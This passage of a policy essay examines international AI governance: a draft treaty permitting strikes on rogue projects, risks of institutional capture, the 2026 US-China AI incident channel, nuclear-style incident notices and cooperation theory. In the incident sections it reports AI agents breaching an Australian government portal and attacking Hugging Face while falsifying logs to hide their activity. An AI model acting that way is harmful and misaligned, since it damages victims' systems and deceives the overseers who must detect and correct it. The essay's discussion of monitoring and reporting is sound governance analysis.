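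Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND disputed the nuclear comparison. Nuclear retaliation answers an attack everyone can see, whereas sabotage would have to come before the danger materialised, based on uncertain intelligence about a rival's progress. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, also doubted that sabotage would work reliably. A state might not detect a dangerous project in time, and the target could rebuild from copies of its models. A government that expected a strike might rush to finish its model or spread the work across hidden sites.

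Verification could reduce some of these risks, since inspectors could show that a feared project did not exist. But declaring sites would also make them easier to attack, as it did with Iran's nuclear sites.

Scher and colleagues try to regulate such attacks. Their draft permits "Protective Actions" against anyone developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, including cyber operations, seizure of chips and military strikes. Under the draft, states should try sanctions first unless time is short, limit harm to civilians, and publish the purpose of an attack and the conditions for ending it. Other parties promise not to retaliate. This seems far too dangerous for an agreement about declarations. Forgetting to declare a run, or disputing how to count its operations, would not show that a state was building a weapon, and a clause permitting strikes would give states a strong reason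 not to join.

Some advocates of Plan A expect AI to make enforcement easier, for instance through reliable lie detection. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the proposal, observes that AI's enforcement abilities would still be rather weak when the deal had to start. The first institution would therefore have to rely on ordinary inspectors and penalties.

### When the institution itself is the danger

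A body that knows the location of every large data centre and can stop training runs would have great power even without an army. Scher and colleagues concede that central computing sites, monitored training and the tracking of researchers could serve authoritarian ends. They consider the present course worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Even if they are right, the comparison does not show that the council they propose would be safe.

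The council has to review each Protective Action afterwards. But a finding needs consensus, so if the United States bombed a data centre in a third country, it could block any finding against itself. The technical body must also give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A smaller member would be opening its data centres to two foreign intelligence services, with no assurance about how they would use what they learned.

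Powerful members can also capture an international body through its budget and senior appointments. In April 2002 the United States forced a vote to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, and won by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States accused him of mismanagement, while he said that his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention had interfered with US plans for war. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not return. A director-general would have even less independence if two governments alone funded the institution and could dismiss its head at will.

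Trager and colleagues want the board to include technical experts and civil society as well as states with and without frontier laboratories. They also warn that states may try to use a monitoring body to get hold of a rival's technology. Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral controls, narrow powers and transparency. A few more specific rules would help:

- The head serves a single fixed term, and only a large majority of all members can dismiss him or her.
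- Members pay several years of dues in advance, so that none can threaten to stop paying during a dispute.
- A member under investigation may present evidence but not vote.
- Inspectors collect evidence, and a separate body recommends penalties.
- Any state can appeal to an outside tribunal, which publishes its reasons.

The United States and China would probably object most to the voting rule, because it removes the protection that made the council acceptable to them. They might accept it for technical findings if they kept their veto over penalties.

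A defender of Plan A in the *AI 2040* discussion argues that surveillance would be a greater danger under the rival plans, because Plan A would leave more companies and countries with frontier AI and let the public see much more of how developers train and regulate it. Competition and publicity are useful checks, but an institution that preserved them would have more sites to inspect.

### The case for unequal terms

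Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council on the grounds that it reflects who holds power. An agreement without the United States or China would fail, and a small council can change a threshold in days. Treating all members equally would also require both countries to show sensitive evidence to dozens of governments, any of which might leak it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty treated its members even less equally, by letting only five of them keep nuclear weapons, and almost every country still joined.

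That treaty has also caused lasting resentment. India never signed it and calls the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Many members complain that the five nuclear powers have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, states outside the council would accept limits on training, research and chip ownership. They could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore these and amend the treaty without their consent. In return, they would mainly gain safety and continued, supervised use of AI chips. An agreement that also blocked their access to advanced models could leave them dependent on a few American and Chinese companies for years.

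Trager and colleagues note that every country has a stake in AI governance but not all have meaningful representation. They suggest that an organisation could monitor companies for states that lack the staff to do so, and help spread safe technology. Small states would therefore have practical reasons to join, but these benefits would not include a vote.

Unequal terms are easier to defend in the example agreement than in a ban. A country with no frontier developer would have no large training runs to declare. It would have to admit inspectors to big data centres and record chip transfers, and in return it would receive warnings. These obligations could grow quickly if the founders lowered the reporting threshold to keep pace with better training methods. If they cut it tenfold every two years, a threshold of 10^26 operations would fall to 10^24 in four years. Developers in India, France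 or South Korea would then have to report ordinary commercial models under rules their governments did not help write.

The founders could meet much of this objection by requiring any new threshold to win a majority of the states with training runs already above it and a majority of all members. Each group could then stop the other from shifting the burden onto it. The draft's provision for temporary emergency changes would still let the institution act while members debated.

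## How states could share warnings and test results

A country without a frontier developer would join an agreement on training runs mainly to receive warnings. Governments can try sharing warnings first, because one state can warn another without admitting an inspector. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, although they had not accepted any limits on training or any inspections.

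### Four kinds of information

States could exchange notices of planned training runs, warnings of incidents, results of model tests, and intelligence about other countries.

| Information | Who holds it | Who gains from sharing | Cost to the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice of a planned run** | The developer, and its government if the law requires a report | Rivals, who get time to respond | Reveals how fast and on what scale its laboratories work |
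| **Warning of an incident** | The developer and the victim, each with part of the story | The victim, other states at risk, and the sender | Embarrassment, legal claims, clues about unreleased models |
| **Results of model tests** | Developers and a few national institutes | States that cannot test the models themselves | Shows rivals what a model can do and attackers where it is weak |
| **Intelligence about others** | A few governments with large intelligence services | States that would otherwise miss a secret run | May expose an informant or a method |

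Governments have the most reason to share incident warnings, because the sender benefits too. If an American company's AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a Chinese network, Washington will want Beijing to know quickly that nobody ordered the intrusion. Giving notice of a planned training run benefits the sender less. If a laboratory announces a 104-day run thirty days ahead, its rivals learn of the model 134 days before it is finished. The laboratory gets comparable information in return only if its rivals also plan runs of similar size and announce them.

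An institute that tests a model with questions about making a pathogen could share its procedure, the model's score and the kind of help the model gave, while keeping the questions secret. The questions are dangerous in themselves, and they stop being a fair test once developers have trained models on them.

States mostly share intelligence with their allies. In November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). To do that, they would presumably have to exchange information about companies and countries outside the group. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

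### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. President Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to such talks the previous November in Woodside, California. Afterwards the White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as a trap. All the officials named in the newspaper's account are American, and Chinese participants might describe the talks differently.

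In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The Los Angeles Times describes this as a promise to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the White House wording is narrower. It would still allow AI to sort data from warning satellites, for example. The two governments did not announce a way to check compliance.

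Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. That changed in spring 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing to hold government talks on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

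On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) adds that the two sides kept export controls, the subject that had derailed the Geneva talks, out of it. Within a week, Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

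Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American fact sheet did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote at the time that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A two-way alert is probably compatible with that position, but a joint secretariat might not be.

Bessent described the plan more fully in New York on 10 November, saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (bdnews24, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, but he did not promise to share any test results. He also confirmed that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. Six days later VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the channel was not yet working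 and that communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials.

The channel made little visible progress when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported a pledge of greater cooperation on AI in the Chinese statement but no major breakthrough. The leaders' verbal understanding on military decisions includes no alert procedure.

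| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Will there be a channel?** | Both governments agreed to one in September; it was not working in mid-November |
| **What triggers a notice?** | "Serious incidents", with no published definition |
| **What must a notice contain?** | Nothing published |
| **Which office sends and answers it?** | None named |
| **Will they share test results?** | Bessent mentioned testing practices only |
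| **Will they announce training runs?** | Not part of the announced agreement |

Military contacts have moved somewhat faster. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on encounters at sea met in Shanghai later that month. The two militaries are also drafting a memorandum on preventing accidents, but differing views within the US administration have slowed it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

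### Nuclear accidents and hotlines

The closest legal model for an AI alert is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The convention entered into force that October.

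The convention applies when an accident at a civilian or military nuclear facility releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and could affect the safety of another state. The state where the accident happens must notify the states at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and then send updates. Every member names a contact point available around the clock. A member that receives a notice may ask for more information, and the sender may mark what it provides as confidential. States may also report accidents with nuclear weapons, but the convention doesn't require it.

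The convention's weak point is that the state where the accident happened decides whether the release could affect other countries, and there is no penalty for staying silent. But neighbours can measure radiation that drifts across their borders, so a state that says nothing is likely to be found out. An AI agent leaves traces in the victim's computers, but these may not show who built the agent.

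Past hotlines show which procedures help states exchange warnings. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a direct link the next year. They used teleprinters instead of telephones because written text is easier to translate and harder to misunderstand. In 1988 they opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which are staffed day and night and exchange notices in fixed formats. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use them for cyber incidents as well. The United States has had less success with China. When it shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call.

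### What an AI notice could contain

Most of the convention's list of contents carries over to AI.

| Subject | Nuclear accident notice | AI incident notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Time and place** | When and exactly where it happened | First and last known activity; systems entered |
| **Source** | The facility involved | The company, the type of model, and the declaration number of its training run |
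| **Cause** | Assumed or established cause | Accident, misuse or unknown |
| **Extent** | Type and amount of radioactive material | Access gained, data copied, whether the agent is still running |
| **Likely spread** | Weather and water conditions | Stolen passwords, network addresses used, other systems at risk |
| **Protection** | Measures taken or planned off site | What the company has shut down; what the victim should do |

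The notice would leave out the model's parameters, training methods and full conversation logs, because a victim does not need them to protect itself. It should also state that sending it is not an admission of legal responsibility. Otherwise government lawyers would hold back each notice until they were sure of the facts.

The trigger for a notice has to be narrow enough that officials read the notices they receive. One version would require a notice when an AI system has taken unauthorised action in another country and that action could cause serious harm or look like a deliberate attack. Entry into a government network would always require one. If every unauthorised visit to a foreign website required a notice, a busy company might produce dozens a week, and officials could miss an important one.

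The reporting deadline should run from the moment the company has good reason to suspect an incident, because it cannot report one it hasn't noticed. The company might have 12 hours to tell its own government, which would then have another 12 to send a first notice, even if incomplete. An update would follow after three days and a full account after thirty. The receiving office would acknowledge the message within an hour, and both offices would exchange test messages every week so that they would notice if one went unanswered. If the incident affected nuclear command systems, the offices would telephone at once. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such cases should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

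Sharing this information depends on domestic law, because governments would have little to share if companies did not report incidents to them. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to do this.

### An AI agent in an Australian government portal

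In 2026 an agent built by OpenAI got into an Australian government health data portal. VOA reports that Australia described it as a breach, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* notes that OpenAI acknowledged it. Under a system for sharing warnings, the United States would have notified Australia.

Whether the breach called for a notice depends on how a reportable incident is defined. Triolo expects an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources to be a likely trigger, which would cover the portal. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, so a breach that damaged nothing might not count. Bessent's phrase, incidents that could threaten national security, could support either answer. The trigger proposed above would have required a notice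 because the portal was a government system.

Deciding when states should share a warning is harder. Another OpenAI incident that summer gives an idea of the delays involved. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. According to VOA, the agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

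If the Australian breach had followed the same course, the company would have recognised its own agent on day 10, counting the day of entry as day 1, and Australia would have received a notice by day 11. Everyone would have met the deadline, even though the agent's operator said nothing for ten days. A duty to notify should therefore come with a duty to monitor agents, for instance by keeping records of their outside connections where the agents cannot alter them.

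The victim may well notice first, as Sweden did in 1986, so states also need to be able to ask questions through the channel. If Australia had spotted the intruder on day 6 and asked whether it came from an American company, a 48-hour deadline for companies to search their records would have given it an answer by day 8, three days sooner than waiting for a notice.

Three days may not matter much between allies. But if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way, according to Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times. A question sent through the channel would at least give the accused government a chance to investigate before the other retaliated. The victim would still need logs or other evidence to check the accused government's answer, because an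 intelligence service that used an AI agent for espionage could call it an accident.

An incident could also expose an undeclared training run if the agent involved used a model from that run, which would give the government a strong reason not to send the notice. Under the example agreement, the secretariat could treat a prompt notice as a late declaration with a lighter penalty, though a state could abuse this by declaring only the runs that went wrong.

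### Common terms and scales

The two governments still used different terms for the technology in their September statements. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted by ChinaTechNews uses "AI" throughout. The Chinese word *anquan* poses a more practical problem because it can mean either safety or security. An English reader of a Chinese notice may not know whether it concerns a faulty system or a hostile attack.

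Agreeing on formats of this kind is mostly a coordination problem, and negotiators can do it before anyone agrees on limits. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's security ministry, has proposed that the two countries agree on common risk terms and response levels. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, suggests using the three risk categories from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and systemic risks.

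The Australian breach would count as a malfunction, but the same breach would count as misuse if a criminal had used an AI agent to carry it out. It may be unclear in the first hours which it is, so a notice needs an "unknown" option. The categories also leave out misuse by governments, which a rival state will suspect first.

A simple system could have three response levels. At the lowest, a state would only record the incident for a later summary. At the middle level, it would notify the other state's contact point within 24 hours, and at the highest, it would call immediately and inform national leaders. The Fukushima accident of March 2011 suggests that states need to be able to revise early ratings. Japan first rated the accident at level 4 on the nuclear industry's seven-level scale, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 after a month.

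Test results need common formats even more. Suppose a model succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts at each hacking task in a test. An institute that allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 10 per cent, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10). A government that compared the two figures might wrongly conclude that a rival's model was far more dangerous than its own. A report should therefore include at least the number of attempts, the tools and time the model had, and whether its safeguards were switched on.

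Agreeing on terms can take years. A working group led by China took about four years to produce a glossary of nuclear terms for the five official nuclear powers, published in 2015. Some of the groundwork exists for AI, since Tsinghua CISS and Brookings have held talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). These talks give officials drafts to start from, though they do not commit either government.

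### Institutes, UN bodies and a registry

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. An international network of these institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. The network has compared testing methods and run joint exercises that tested the same model in different languages or on tasks for AI agents. The exercises showed that small differences in method could change the results considerably. In 2024 the British and American institutes also jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

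Early access to models depends on the host government as well as on the companies. The United States blocked Britain's early access to American models for part of 2026, lifting the block in October. If a close ally can lose access, other countries can hardly plan their safety measures around it. A member that wanted a reliable supply of test results would need a written commitment, with agreed grounds and time limits for any suspension.

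China does not belong to the network. Its counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing research institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, thinks the Chinese government backs the association mainly to take part in global discussions, while the government's immediate priority at home is innovation. The association could exchange testing methods with foreign institutes, but its power to make a Chinese company hand over an incident report at short notice is much less certain.

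The United Nations includes more countries but provides less detailed information. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientific experts to summarise research on the risks and benefits of AI. It also created an annual Global Dialogue, where governments and others exchange experience. Both cover only non-military uses. They can spread knowledge to countries without a testing institute, but a yearly assessment is too infrequent to warn states of urgent dangers.

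As of early December 2026, none of these bodies verifies training runs. The institutes test models that companies choose to give them, and the UN panel works mainly from published research. Neither has the power to inspect a data centre or compare a declaration with chip records.

In an October 2026 letter, scientists asked for a registry of AI incidents. Unlike the alert channel, a registry would collect cases over time, including near misses too small to need an urgent notice. One agent slipping out of a test environment may look like bad luck, but twelve such cases at five companies would point to a common flaw that no single company could see from its own records. The IAEA runs a comparable database on lost and stolen nuclear material. States report to it voluntarily, members can see the details, and the public gets mostly totals. An AI registry might have to start on similar terms, since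 companies that feared lawsuits and bad publicity would otherwise report little.

### Why secrecy can increase sharing

The nuclear database is confidential, even though the institution that keeps it is meant to make states more open. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) that institutions have to give up some openness to get the most useful information. A government that knows of another's violation often stays silent because publishing the evidence would reveal how it was obtained. The violator could then find the informant or change its methods. Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. An international body can ease it by screening its staff, storing files securely and limiting who may read them, as long as it still acts on what it learns.

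Suppose a government values protecting its source five times as much as exposing a secret training run. It would share its evidence if the chance of a leak were below 20 per cent. If it had to show the evidence to 40 member governments, each with a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the overall chance of a leak would be 33 per cent, so it would not share. It would share the evidence with a small security-cleared staff that had a 5 per cent chance of leaking it.

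Carnegie and Carson's main evidence concerns the IAEA. They gathered data on intelligence that states gave the agency and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. After the agency improved its protection of secrets, states shared more intelligence with it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They found similar patterns in war crimes trials, trade disputes and investment disputes. For example, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia let prosecutors use confidential material to find new evidence but barred them from disclosing it without the provider's consent.

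The statistical result is suggestive, but other changes at the time may help explain it. The agency strengthened its protections in the years after the Gulf War, when governments were also alarmed by Iraq's secret programme and had given inspectors wider powers. Protecting information doesn't always persuade a government to share it. The United States briefed the IAEA on a suspected Syrian reactor only in April 2008, seven months after Israel had bombed it. Inspectors might have got in the way of the attack, and no confidentiality system could have removed that reason for secrecy.

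In AI, the argument applies best to company secrets. A laboratory would tell a secure body more about an escaped agent or a weakness in its model than it would publish. Triolo similarly expects the US–China channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Sharing intelligence about secret training runs would be harder if the United States and China ran the institution together. The IAEA can receive a tip about Iran without showing it to Iran, but a secretariat staffed by both governments would include people from the accused state. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would even give both founders everything the technical body received, so an American agency with an informant in a Chinese data centre would not hand over a report. The founders could let a small unit with staff from other countries receive tips, but each founder would have to accept that the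 unit might hold secrets about it.

Acting on a tip can also reveal it. If inspectors go straight to an unmarked warehouse, its owner will guess that someone informed them. At declared sites, the institution could mix four visits based on tips with sixteen chosen at random, so that any one visit would have a 20 per cent chance of resulting from a tip. This does not work for an undeclared building, because a random draw from the list of declared sites could not have picked it.

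Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that their solution gives well-informed states subtle influence. A government with good intelligence can report its rivals and stay silent about its friends, and a body that keeps intelligence secret cannot show outsiders the evidence it relied on. Other states would need a reason to believe that the body checks what it receives. The IAEA gave them one in March 2003, when it announced that documents the United States had passed to it about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger were forgeries. An AI institution would need the same technical ability to check evidence, and enough independence to contradict the government that supplied it.

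## Which parts of cooperation theory hold for AI

Governments that distrust one another may still benefit from a body that checks facts for all of them. The best-known explanation is in Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984). After the Second World War, the United States was powerful enough to set up the main economic institutions, including the International Monetary Fund and the GATT trade agreement. By the 1970s it was less dominant, but the institutions carried on. Keohane wanted to explain this without assuming that governments are generous, so he started from the same premise as the realists, who see world politics as a contest between self-interested states with no government above them. In a later reply to the realist John Mearsheimer, he still called his approach "utilitarian and rationalistic", like realism.

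Keohane's theory explains how rich market economies, most of them American allies, cooperated over trade and oil. It may not hold for cooperation between the United States and China on AI, so each of its conditions needs to be tested separately.

### What institutions supply

Keohane's reasoning builds on the economist Ronald Coase's work on bargaining. For example, soot from a paint factory might dirty the washing that a laundry hangs outside. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would need $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to clean up, and both gain. But this works only if the law is clear, both sides know the facts, and bargaining takes no money or effort. None of these conditions holds between states, and Keohane concluded that states create institutions to supply some of what is missing.

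He considers information the most important of these. A buyer who can't tell a sound used car from a bad one will offer a low price, so owners of sound cars don't sell. Similarly, a government that can't tell whether its partner will keep a promise gives the promise little weight, and governments fail to sign agreements that would help both sides. An institution can set a standard of behaviour and publish evidence of who meets it. This part of the theory applies well to training runs, where declarations can be checked against chip records.

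Institutions also make bargaining easier. Once governments have agreed on how to count operations, they can use the same method for thresholds, notices and inspections. A permanent forum lets negotiators trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another.

Reputation gives a selfish government a reason to keep a promise that has become inconvenient, since others will demand better terms from a known cheat or refuse to deal with it. However, Keohane notes that reputation works this way only when a state's actions are not secret and others can still retaliate. Neither condition would hold for a hidden training run that produced a lasting lead. Reputation should therefore deter late notices and missing records better than it deters such a run, which is the violation governments fear most.

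An agreement can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent, much as insurance can make people careless with their property. A laboratory might treat any run just below the threshold as officially safe and skip tests it would otherwise have done.

Keohane argues that institutions are easier to maintain than to create. Officials who meet regularly learn how their counterparts think, and governments hesitate to abandon rules that took years to negotiate. But founding an institution may take a dominant power or a sudden crisis, such as the oil shock that led to the International Energy Agency in 1974. Almost no such institutions exist for AI yet, and the theory gives more reason to expect a working one to survive than to expect states to create one.

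### Repetition and a lead that lasts

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, both sides cheat. If they play repeatedly, each can punish cheating by withdrawing its own cooperation later. Axelrod (2000) explains that this gives players a reason to cooperate if they don't know when the game will end. How much they must care about the future for this to work depends on the payoffs and how quickly the other side responds.

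Let *T* be what a state gets in each period from cheating alone, *R* what it gets from joint restraint, and *P* what it gets from joint racing. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives the next period compared with the present one. Suppose the other side takes *k* periods to answer the cheating, after which both race for good. The totals are:

- Restraint: *R* / (1 − δ)
- Cheating: [*T*(1 − δ^*k*) + *P*δ^*k*] / (1 − δ)

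Restraint is at least as good when:

δ^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With the earlier payoffs of 5 for a secret lead, 4 for joint restraint and 2 for joint racing, the right side is 1/3. It rises to 0.89 if a secret lead is worth 20. The table shows the lowest δ that sustains restraint when each period is one month.

| Value of a secret lead | Answer after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
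|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| **10** | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| **20** | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A monthly δ of 0.98 means valuing next year's benefits at about 79 per cent of this year's. Many governments might be that patient, though a leader about to leave office might not. If inspectors cut the detection delay from six months to one, a government could value next year's benefits at only a quarter of this year's and still have reason to show restraint.

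The formula assumes that the other side can still respond when it discovers the cheating. A lead in AI might remove that ability, for example if the leader could disable its rival's computer networks or improve its own models faster than anyone could follow. Let *w* be the chance that one successful secret run gives the cheat its higher payoff permanently. The condition becomes:

(1 − *w*) × δ^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

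Suppose δ^*k* is 0.98, which represents a patient government facing a fast response. If a secret lead is worth 5, restraint holds only if *w*, the chance that the lead lasts, is below about 66 per cent. If the lead is worth 20, *w* has to be below about 9 per cent. If the lead is certain to last, no amount of patience helps, because there is no later period in which to punish the cheating.

A known end date would also weaken cooperation. If both governments expected the race to end in a particular month, each would gain by cheating just before then. Anticipating this, each would gain by cheating a month earlier, and so on back to the present. Keohane doubts that people reason this way in practice. Nobody knows when the AI race will end, which also helps. But a government convinced that the decisive training run was only months away would have much less reason to protect future cooperation,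 however well it had cooperated until then.

### When the rival gains more

Keohane mentions that governments may refuse a deal that benefits everyone if it helps others more. He treats this mostly as a special case. Joseph Grieco, a realist, argued in 1988 that it is a general obstacle, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. In his account, a state values a deal roughly as follows:

value = own gain − *s* × (partner's gain − own gain)

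Here *s* measures how much a state minds gaining less than its rival. If an agreement brings the leader a gain of 1 and its rival a gain of 3, the leader values it at 1 − 2*s* and rejects it once *s* exceeds 0.5. It would do so even if all declarations were honest and inspections were perfect. Grieco found such worries about trade rules even between the United States and its European allies.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the problem shrinks quickly as the number of states grows. Suppose two states make a deal that brings one of them 2 and the other 3. If there are no other states, the first state falls behind by 1. If nine other states gain nothing, the average gain of its ten rivals is only 0.3, so it moves ahead of their average by 1.7. This argument is least helpful for frontier AI, where the two leading states mainly compare themselves with each other. It would be more relevant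 if a third country came close enough to benefit from their rivalry.

Robert Powell's answer, also from 1991, is more useful. He assumed that states care about their own welfare and asked when a rival's larger gain would threaten that welfare. A gap is dangerous if the rival can turn it into military force and use that force without unacceptable losses. If war would be too destructive, states can tolerate unequal gains. Nuclear weapons make war between the United States and China extremely destructive, so by this reasoning an ordinary lead in AI need not prevent a deal. Grieco's problem would return in full if a lead let one side find the other's missile submarines or disable its command system.

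Incident notices give neither side much of an advantage, so relative gains should matter little when states share them. Relative gains are a bigger concern with advance notice of training runs, because the side that is behind learns more than it reveals. Sharing methods for making models more capable would be the hardest to defend within the leading state.

### How many states have to be watched

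Keohane expects cooperation to be easier among a few states that watch one another closely. If each member of an agreement has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of starting a secret run, the chance of at least one such run in a given year is 4 per cent with two members and 55 per cent with forty.

Punishment also becomes harder as the number of states grows. Suppose a sanction costs the state that imposes it 10 and brings benefits of 100, shared equally among the states that keep the rules. If there are two such states, each gets 50, and either would gain by acting alone. If there are forty, each gets 2.5 and would rather leave the sanction to another state. Keohane saw this difficulty in trade, where GATT members had used the provision for retaliation only once by the time he wrote, without success.

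The concentrated chip supply makes both tasks easier. In the example, if only eight of the forty members can assemble enough chips for a large run, the chance of a secret run falls to 15 per cent. A few suppliers can also impose a serious penalty without organising the other members. This advantage shrinks as China makes more of its own chips.

A large institution also needs members that will contribute. Keohane observes that weak states are keenest to join schemes for sharing research, since they have much to gain and little to give, but these schemes fail without strong states. Institutions often respond by reserving some benefits for members. Only members of the International Energy Agency, for example, may draw on its emergency oil-sharing scheme. An AI institution could similarly reserve detailed warnings and test results for states that keep proper records. But it could not stop other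 states from benefiting from fewer dangerous runs, so some would still prefer not to join.

### Managing lapses or punishing them

Governments appear to keep most of their treaties. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) regard this as a sensible working assumption that nobody can prove. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate.

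Chayes and Chayes give practical reasons for assuming that states generally comply with treaties. Officials have too little time to reconsider every obligation, so they usually follow the rule. States also shape treaties to suit their interests before they sign. For example, the State Department drafted the final American position for the 1985 ozone convention, and nine other parts of the government cleared it. When a state does fall short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or unexpected social and economic change. They recommend help, discussion and greater openness, with only a small role for punishment. They would also judge a treaty by whether its members find overall compliance acceptable, even if some members break some clauses.

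Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but argue that states may choose treaties that ask little of them, and then keep those treaties without any threat of punishment. They imagine a school official who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed an orchestra. She counts wrong notes at its concerts, finds hardly any and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, when in fact the orchestra has switched to easier music. Downs, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, notes that the spread of cooperation in fields as different as security and human rights had led many scholars to doubt the value of enforcement.

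To correct for this, Downs and his co-authors measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their model, two states begin with tariffs of 100 per cent and give the next period 0.95 times the weight of the current one. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut in tariffs. Deeper cuts require the threat of longer retaliation, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

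Chayes and Chayes probably have the better account of incident notices, because the sender usually gains from explaining what happened. If a notice arrives late, the likely causes are an unclear definition of "incident" or a lack of technical staff, and a clearer form or a training course would do more good than a sanction. Clearer forms and training will not help, however, when reporting the incident would expose a secret run or an intelligence operation.

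Limits on training fit the argument of Downs and colleagues better, and their depth can grow while the text stays the same. Suppose a cap stands at 10^27 operations, and the largest run that any laboratory wants is 2 × 10^26. Every laboratory can comply without changing its plans. If planned runs grow fivefold each year, the largest will reach the cap after one year and will have to be cut by 80 per cent after two. Perfect compliance in the first two years would then be weak evidence of compliance in the third.

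The example agreement falls between the two because it ends the secrecy of training runs without limiting their size. States give up little while secrecy is worth little, but a government that thinks surprise could decide the race would be making a deep commitment. A state with missing records or badly prepared declarations should get help, while one that conceals a run should face a penalty larger than what it hoped to gain.

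An agreement can also fail even if every state complies with it. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention kept exactly to their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if states complied with an outdated compute threshold.

### Who notices a breach

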